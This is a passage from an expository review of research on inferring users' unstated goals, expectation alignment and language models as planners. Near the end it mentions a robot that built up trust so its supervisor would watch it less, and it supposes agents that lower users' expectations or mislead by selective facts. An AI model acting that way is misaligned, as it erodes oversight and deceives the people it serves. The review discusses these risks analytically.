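The user wants at least the tea and at most everything in S. If the robot finds a plan that makes every fact in S true, that plan must satisfy the user, and the robot doesn't need to ask anything. Here it can't, because one of those facts is that it used the ladder, so it has to find out which facts matter to the user. It asks about one fact at a time, for example whether the user would mind if it didn't use the ladder. Asking "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't help, because people don't mention things they can't imagine being otherwise, such as that tea contains water.

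To choose its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fact is to be part of the goal. Someone who suggests five steps for a job that needs two probably wants something extra. For each fact, the robot finds the shortest plan in M^H that makes the tea and makes that fact true. If this plan and the user's differ by n steps, the fact gets a weight proportional to e^(−n), so a smaller difference makes the fact more likely. Good leaves require all five steps and get a weight of 1, while using water requires only two and gets e^(−3), or about 0.05. The robot then favours questions whose answers are likely to settle whether it can satisfy the user.

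The robot gives up if the user wants a fact it can't achieve, or several facts it can't achieve together. It succeeds as soon as it finds a plan that achieves the stated goal, every fact the user has confirmed and every fact it hasn't yet asked about. In the tea example, this took 4.2 questions on average and eight at most. Only the ladder prevents the robot from finding such a plan, so the questions end once it asks about the ladder. Going through eight facts in random order would reach the ladder after 4.5 questions on average, so the robot did hardly better than chance.

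Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one fact at random from each goal and created M^H by deleting some preconditions and effects from the robot's model. In 13 problems the robot could recreate the user's whole expected final state and asked nothing. In the other 12, taken together, it asked 63 per cent of the questions it could have asked. The share was about 90 per cent in the five block-stacking problems, one of which took an average of 6.4 questions out of a possible 7. Simulating the user's plan eliminated 406 of the questions that the robot would have asked if it had asked about every fact, and the rest of the method eliminated only 71. The theory is about facts that users omit because of a mistaken belief, but the researchers chose the omitted facts at random, so the test also provides little evidence about why users leave things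 out.

### The expectations behind a reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extend the idea to Markov decision processes, where users state objectives as rewards. They define an expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits a given set of states, with later visits counting for less. "Never enter the puddle" means a frequency of zero, and "reach the door" means a frequency above zero. A user accepts a reward function if every policy they think the agent might choose would meet all their expectations in M^H. The reward is misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies in M^R breaks an expectation.

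They argue that sometimes no single reward can suit both models. Their example is an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user has them the wrong way round:

| | Left switch leads to | Right switch leads to |
|---|---|---|
| User's model, M^H | Safe state | Unsafe state |
| Agent's model, M^R | Unsafe state | Safe state |

Rewards in this example depend on the current state and the action taken there, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. The reward function therefore consists of two numbers, one for each switch. The user wants the agent to press the left switch and so must give that switch the higher reward, but an agent that maximizes this reward ends up in the unsafe state. Equal rewards don't help, because pressing the left switch would still be an optimal choice. A higher reward for the right switch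 would work, but the user would reject it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there is no single "true" reward and that methods such as inverse reward design can't solve the problem. The example doesn't support such a general conclusion. The same reward would work in both models if the agent earned it for reaching the safe state, or if the end states allowed a "stay" action that could carry a reward. Inverse reward design typically bases rewards on features of the states a robot visits, such as the terrain, and the paper's own experiments also attach rewards to states.

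The theorem does hold for rewards on states, but showing this takes a different example. Suppose the user wants the agent to visit both room A and room B, and the agent earns a reward for every step it spends in a room. The user thinks the agent will enter A first and can then either stay there or move permanently to B. To make it move, the user must reward B more than A. In fact the agent enters B first, and with those rewards it stays there and never visits A.

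The practical problem is to infer users' expectations from the rewards they specify. People also use rewards to suggest how to do a task, so users don't necessarily want high-reward states or want to avoid low-reward ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that confusing such means with real goals, even slightly, can cause severe misalignment. This can happen when the agent can't visit high-reward states often but can keep returning to states that are valuable mainly as a route to them.

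Mechergui and Sreedharan look at whole policies instead, and assume that the user expects the agent to behave optimally. The user then can't have meant to forbid a state that some optimal policy in M^H visits, or to require a state that some optimal policy skips. They check each state with linear programs, which maximize a weighted sum under linear constraints. One program finds the optimal policy that visits the state most, and if that policy never visits it, the state may be forbidden. Another searches for an optimal policy that avoids the state, and if none exists, the state may be a goal.

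A further program then searches M^R for a policy that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and visits all the possible goals. Such a policy may not exist, so each state s has a variable d(s) ≥ 0 for how far the policy falls short there. Writing x(s) for how often the policy visits s, the program minimizes the sum of all the d(s), subject to

x(s) − d(s) = 0 for possibly forbidden states, and x(s) + d(s) ≥ 0 for possible goals.

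The agent asks the user about states where d(s) is positive, then runs the program again with the answers. As printed, the constraint on goals has no effect, because x(s) and d(s) can't be negative and the constraint therefore holds even if the agent never visits the goal. The constraint for goals the user has confirmed has the same flaw. Replacing the zero with a small positive number would fix both. The error may be only a misprint, but the paper's guarantee that its policies never violate an expectation depends on correcting it.

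The researchers tested the method on five kinds of grid world, with grids from 3×3 to 12×12. The simulated user was wrong about something in each, such as where the puddles were or which doors the robot could use. The method asked between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, with the most on an 11×11 grid of 121 states. Minimax-regret querying, an existing method that also asks users about side effects, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A modified version of inverse reward design was much faster than the new method but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. It was a weak competitor because the researchers had removed its reasoning about possible true rewards and it couldn't ask questions, while the new method could and always received correct answers.

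### What the user thinks is unavoidable

Both methods need to know the user's model, M^H. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), which Sreedharan co-wrote, uses a set of possible user models instead. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they would like to see. They don't mention the centre because they think every route goes through it. An agent that takes the metro reaches the museum but skips the centre.

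The method looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every path to the goal passes through. Any bottleneck in a possible user model might be something the user wants but hasn't mentioned. The set of possible models can be infinite. Whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities, so with finitely many states there are finitely many cases to check. To test a state, the method makes the penalty for passing through it larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, some path to the goal avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck.

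If the agent can visit all the candidates on its way to the goal, it does so without asking. Otherwise it first asks about the ones it can't reach. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order is optimal, since the agent would have to settle those cases eventually. The agent then plans its remaining questions as a Markov decision process to minimize the number it expects to need.

In four kinds of small grid world with 16 or 36 states, the method asked 2.0 to 4.3 questions on average, while an agent that asked about every candidate needed 3.7 to 7.7. With 64 states, the method averaged 3.2 questions in the maze, compared with 11.6 for the other agent, and the reduction was similar in two other worlds. In the fourth, a set of connected rooms, it asked no fewer questions. Part of the computation also took over five minutes, a long time for a grid of 64 squares.

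The version of the paper published in 2026 adds a study with 54 people, who compared two robots acting as a tour guide or an office assistant. One robot asked about every possible location or action, which meant 22 questions on the tour and five in the office. The other asked a single question about a bottleneck. Overall, 68.5 per cent would have bought the second robot, a statistically significant majority, though the result for the office assistant alone was not significant. The study didn't measure whether the second robot was as good at giving people what they wanted.

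Participants' answers matched the best way of doing the task only 68.1 per cent of the time. Tulli and colleagues take this as evidence that people's assumptions differ from the robot's, as their theory predicts. But some mismatches may be participants' mistakes, and the method assumes that users always answer correctly. If a user wrongly says that a state doesn't matter, the agent drops it and never asks about it again.

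Another option is to change the environment so that the agent has less to ask about. In *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2026, first released in 2024), Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan measure the difference between the state a robot reaches and the state the user expected. They then look for the smallest set of changes to the environment that reduces this difference. Moving the good tea leaves to a lower shelf would be one such change. When the robot can't calculate the difference exactly, the method uses upper and lower bounds. It reduced the difference on several planning benchmarks, but it is only useful where someone can change the environment before the robot starts.

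### Assumptions about users and agents

All these methods treat the user's original expectations as the target, even though some expectations depend on false beliefs. Someone who wants a robot to avoid a corridor they think is flooded may stop caring once they learn it is dry. Sreedharan anticipated this problem in a 2023 article, which proposes that an agent that finds an opportunity the user has overlooked should tell the user and pursue it only if the user then changes their expectations. None of the alignment algorithms does this yet. They ask users what they want without first correcting their false beliefs, although model reconciliation was designed to correct such beliefs.

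Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, go further and argue that people's expectations and values keep changing in response to what agents do. They propose an agent that estimates hidden states such as trust and earns rewards for both doing the task and satisfying the user. It might slow down, for example, to win back a user's trust. They warn that an agent can use the same means to influence people for better or for worse. Their proposal arguably adds to that risk, because if satisfaction depends on expectations, the agent could earn more reward by lowering the user's expectations than by doing the task better. A fixed target doesn't create that incentive, but the agent can then end up pursuing wishes the user no longer has.

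Sreedharan's account also doesn't address whether the user's wishes are good. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat whether those wishes fit society's values as a separate problem, so an agent that did exactly what a malicious user expected would count as aligned. The account applies only to agents that pursue the objective they receive and use the user's answers as intended. It doesn't cover an agent that has learned a different goal during training, which could cause harm even if the user's model of the task were perfectly accurate.

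## Language models as planners and assistants, 2022–2026

Every method described so far requires someone to write an explicit model of the task, which a planner then searches for a plan. Large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, seemed able to plan without a written task model or a search. In the early 2020s many researchers reported that language models could reason and plan, but often tested them on tasks like planning a menu or a wedding, where a plan can sound plausible even if nobody has checked that it would work.

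### Testing whether language models can plan

In *PlanBench* (2022), Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, including Sreedharan and Kambhampati, set out to provide a test whose answers a computer could check. The main task is Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research. Coloured blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and a hand can move one block at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down or stack it on another block, but it can only take a block that has nothing on top.

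Suppose the yellow block is on the orange one, the red block is on the blue one, and the goal is to put orange on red. The shortest plan is to unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. When GPT-4 attempted this problem, it also moved red to the table before picking up orange. This step was unnecessary, but the plan counted as a success because it reached the goal.

The prompt contains the rules in plain English, a solved example and a new problem. A program translates the answer into the planning language PDDL, and a plan checker called VAL tests whether each action is possible at that point in the plan and whether the plan reaches the goal. The benchmark also covers Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages. It includes seven other kinds of question, such as what state a plan leads to or how to recover from an unexpected change.

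A language model might solve Blocksworld by drawing on training text about stacking blocks instead of reasoning from the rules. To test for this, the benchmark includes versions with the words disguised. In one, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and a block on the table becomes a "planet". In another, random strings replace the names. The rules stay the same, so the change makes no difference to a conventional planner. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguises at the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners didn't depend on particular domains.

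Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested five OpenAI models in this way. The table shows how many problems each solved with one example in the prompt:

| Model | Blocksworld (of 600) | Logistics (of 200) | Blocksworld, misleading words (of 600) | Blocksworld, random strings (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | not tested | 0 | 1 |
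| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| InstructGPT-3.5 | 54 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 28 | 26 | 12 |

The problems had only three to five blocks, and 39 of 50 people given one of them found a valid plan. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised its score to only 122. Many of GPT-4's mistakes went beyond illegal moves. Even when the researchers ignored every precondition and every effect that makes a fact false, about 39 per cent of its Blocksworld plans missed the goal. They concluded that language models could not plan on their own and that any success came from matching patterns.

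The first conclusion fitted the models of the time. The second was less secure, because the researchers tested people only on ordinary Blocksworld, so nobody knows how well they would have done on the version with misleading words. More reasoning might also help the models. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to write out the state before and after each action, its score barely changed on ordinary Blocksworld (214), but rose from 26 to 54 on the misleading version.

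Language models were more useful when other software checked or repaired their work. LPG, a conventional planner, starts from a draft plan and fixes its flaws until the plan is valid. In Blocksworld, it needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. In Logistics, it needed 51.3 steps from GPT-4's draft and 77.5 from an empty plan. But the finished plans were longer when LPG started from GPT-4's draft rather than an empty plan, with 10.8 actions against 8.5 in Blocksworld and 32.2 against 23.7 in Logistics. When the problems were described in misleading words, GPT-4's drafts saved no search steps.

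The researchers also used VAL to send GPT-4 the errors in its plans, and let it try again up to 15 times. Out of 50 problems it had previously failed in each domain, it now solved 41 in Blocksworld and 35 in Logistics, but only 5 in the version with misleading words. In a test with people, the 48 participants who saw GPT-4's suggestions did no better and were no faster than the 49 who worked alone. Three participants accepted wrong suggestions, and two of those three submitted them as their own plans.

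### Better tests and better models

By 2025 many groups were building planners from language models and designing their own tests. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, a position paper, Katz, Kokel, Sreedharan and colleagues (2025) argued that much of this work repeated mistakes that planning researchers had already made and corrected. Some benchmarks took puzzles from websites that also publish the answers, so models may have seen the solutions during training. Others relied on language models to judge answers or write the questions. In one, "get-pop", an action for getting a soda, became getting the population of an object. A test can also look harder than it is. For example, a problem with 20 blocks involves moving at most five if no plan has more than ten steps.

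They propose adopting the planning community's methods. Researchers should define the states, actions and goals exactly, generate new problems for each test and check every plan with separate software. They should compare a planner only with others that offer the same guarantees, and report how much computing each one used. Programs that generate new problems already exist for more than 60 planning domains.

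Katz and colleagues also answer the objection that guarantees hardly matter if a language model can keep trying until a checker accepts its plan. They argue that valid plans may be so rare that this takes far too many attempts. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step plan takes fewer than three attempts on average, but a 1,000-step plan takes about 23,000. Their argument therefore depends on how often models make mistakes, and newer models make far fewer.

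Two of their points weaken the evidence from Sreedharan's own earlier tests. Blocksworld is easy if any valid plan is accepted, because a planner can put every block on the table and then build the stacks, so results there may not carry over to other planning problems. They also suggest that disguising a domain with meaningless or misleading names may make it unsuitable for testing language models, because the names can create ambiguity unrelated to planning.

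The strongest evidence against the 2023 conclusion comes from a study that followed these guidelines. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These were much harder than the problems in PlanBench. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no other software to help it, while each conventional planner had 30 minutes. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each solved, including results for newer models that the researchers added after the first release:

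| Language model or planner | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (conventional planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four, most heavily in Rovers, where it solved 16 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Several of the language models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

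These results overturn the conclusion that language models can't plan on their own. They also undermine the claim that success depends on familiar words, though disguising the words still lowers scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory might have helped it there. But disguising the words lowered its score by seven problems in those four domains combined, and by seven in the other four. If recognition had kept its score up, the score should have fallen more in the domains it didn't recognize.

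Other conclusions from 2023 still hold. A language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, and Corrêa and colleagues checked every one with VAL, as the earlier researchers had. Language models also use far more computing power than conventional planners, which often solve a problem in seconds on a single processor core. The study accepted any valid plan, but the researchers thought conventional planners still had a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

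One way to get such a guarantee is to have a language model write a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal. If the heuristic never overestimates that cost, the standard search method A* will find a lowest-cost plan. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics written by language models with proofs that they never overestimate.

A model that is good at producing plans may not be good at related skills. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analyses models' answers to eight kinds of question about actions, states and plans, and finds evidence for two distinct planning abilities. On PlanBench, GPT-4 had judged 59 per cent of plans correctly but predicted the state a plan leads to only 32 per cent of the time.

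### Writing the model instead of the plan

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues thought that language models were much better at knowing what actions do than at arranging them into a sequence that works. So in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), they had GPT-4 write the model of the task and left the planning to a conventional planner.

GPT-4 received a description of the setting and a short description of each action, one action at a time. For each action, it wrote the preconditions and effects in PDDL, using facts it had already defined or adding new ones to a shared list. It then went through all the actions again with the complete list, because a fact introduced for one action can reveal a gap in another. For example, opening a cupboard introduces the fact that cupboards can be closed, which matters for taking something out of one.

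Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's models of 41 actions across three domains. GPT-3.5 made more than 350. Three of GPT-4's errors were in syntax, which software can detect, and the rest were mistakes about the task. In one, the robot could pick up an object with other things stacked on it. GPT-4 corrected all the factual errors after 59 messages in plain English, such as a reminder that food can no longer be picked up once it has been mashed.

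The researchers then compared three ways of using the corrected models on 27 household tasks and 21 delivery tasks:

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 plans, with errors reported by VAL | 48% | 33% |
| A conventional planner uses the model | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 had a plain-English version of the same model when it planned alone, so missing information doesn't explain its low scores. The conventional planner failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's goal into PDDL.

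Newer language models would probably narrow this gap, but a written model has other advantages. A user who corrects it once doesn't have to correct the same mistake in every later plan. The written model also provides the M^R (the agent's model of the task) that Sreedharan's explanation methods need. The approach's weakness is that someone has to find the errors. The study shows that GPT-4 could correct mistakes that experts pointed out, but it doesn't show that ordinary users would notice them.

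One advantage of GPT-4 was that it rarely added odd but harmless actions, whereas the conventional planner sometimes did things like leave a knife on a toaster. Guan and colleagues suggest that language models have learned people's unstated preferences. That would make them useful for explicable planning, where the agent needs to know what its user would find strange.

*Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) is about changing existing models that need it. Many different edits might make a faulty model work, and a language model can suggest which is most likely to be true of the world. This might also help expose a lie told through model reconciliation, since the false facts may be unlikely. The paper acknowledges that language models can lack specialist knowledge and that their suggestions are hard to tailor to a particular user. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey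 of this area, lists preliminary work by Sikes, Sreedharan and others on deriving planning models from JavaScript code.

### What a personal assistant needs to know

An assistant has to do more than plan well. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) consider a personal assistant built on a language model, with access to its user's calendar and email. Reuth Mirsky and Sreedharan edited the report, which appeared in November 2026 as part of a larger report by researchers who work on autonomous agents.

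In their scenario, the user asks the assistant to organize a busy week. The assistant first has to understand the user, including whether a declined meeting reflects a lasting preference or just a bad day. It also has to recognize the limits of its authority. It may be fine to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting, and an assistant that asks about everything is little use. The assistant must also handle any conflicts between the user's wishes and other people's, and decide what personal information to reveal.

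Some of those people may misstate when they are free in order to get a better slot. The assistant could also mislead its user by choosing which true facts to mention. The last challenge is for the assistant and the user to learn from each other over time. The assistant should remember corrections, and the user should learn when to trust it while staying able to manage without it.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that a fluent language model can give a plausible account of what someone wants without keeping a consistent picture of that person. They propose combining it with an explicit model of the user's beliefs, goals and intentions. The language model would suggest interpretations, and the explicit model would record the evidence for each one, how certain it is and how it has changed. For example, an entry might state that the user avoids early meetings, cite three refusals in October as evidence,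 and note that this may no longer be true. The assistant could then check the entry before acting on it, and the user could correct it.

This extends M^H, the user's model of the agent, into a fuller record of the user. It could also spare people from writing such models by hand. But the proposal is a research agenda without experiments of its own, and its authors acknowledge that formal guarantees can fail when the language model misinterprets the user. Recording a misinterpretation does not correct it, but does make it easier to find.

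Their standard for trust is appropriate reliance, meaning that people should delegate when the agent is competent and check or intervene when it isn't. User approval alone is therefore a poor measure of success. They also warn that an agent seeking more autonomy should still respect the limits its user has set. The robot in *Trust-Aware Planning*, which built up trust so that its supervisor would watch it less, had no such constraint.

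The report links recent security incidents involving AI agents to language-model researchers' failure to learn from earlier work on agents, but it doesn't examine whether that work would have prevented the incidents. Sreedharan's published views on current AI are mainly about how agents interact with people and how people specify what they want.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues partly tested the proposal in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026). In their system, a language model translates a user's question into formal terms, a conventional program works out which goals conflict, and the language model explains the result in everyday language. The researchers asked 131 people to choose activities for a family afternoon that was too short to fit every activity. Each activity was worth points, and the best possible total was 27. One group could talk to the language model, while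 the other chose questions from a fixed list and received standard answers.

People who used the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. Their plans scored an average of 20.8 points against 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The researchers take this as a sign that conversation helps people who engage with it, but it could equally mean that more motivated participants asked more questions and planned better.

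This matches the report's warning that approval is a poor guide to whether an agent is helping. It provides less evidence about explicit models of the user, because the system kept a history of the conversation but no separate record of what the user believed. It also does not show whether people relied on the system appropriately. The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the explanations it wrote. A test of appropriate reliance would have to include some wrong explanations to see whether users noticed.
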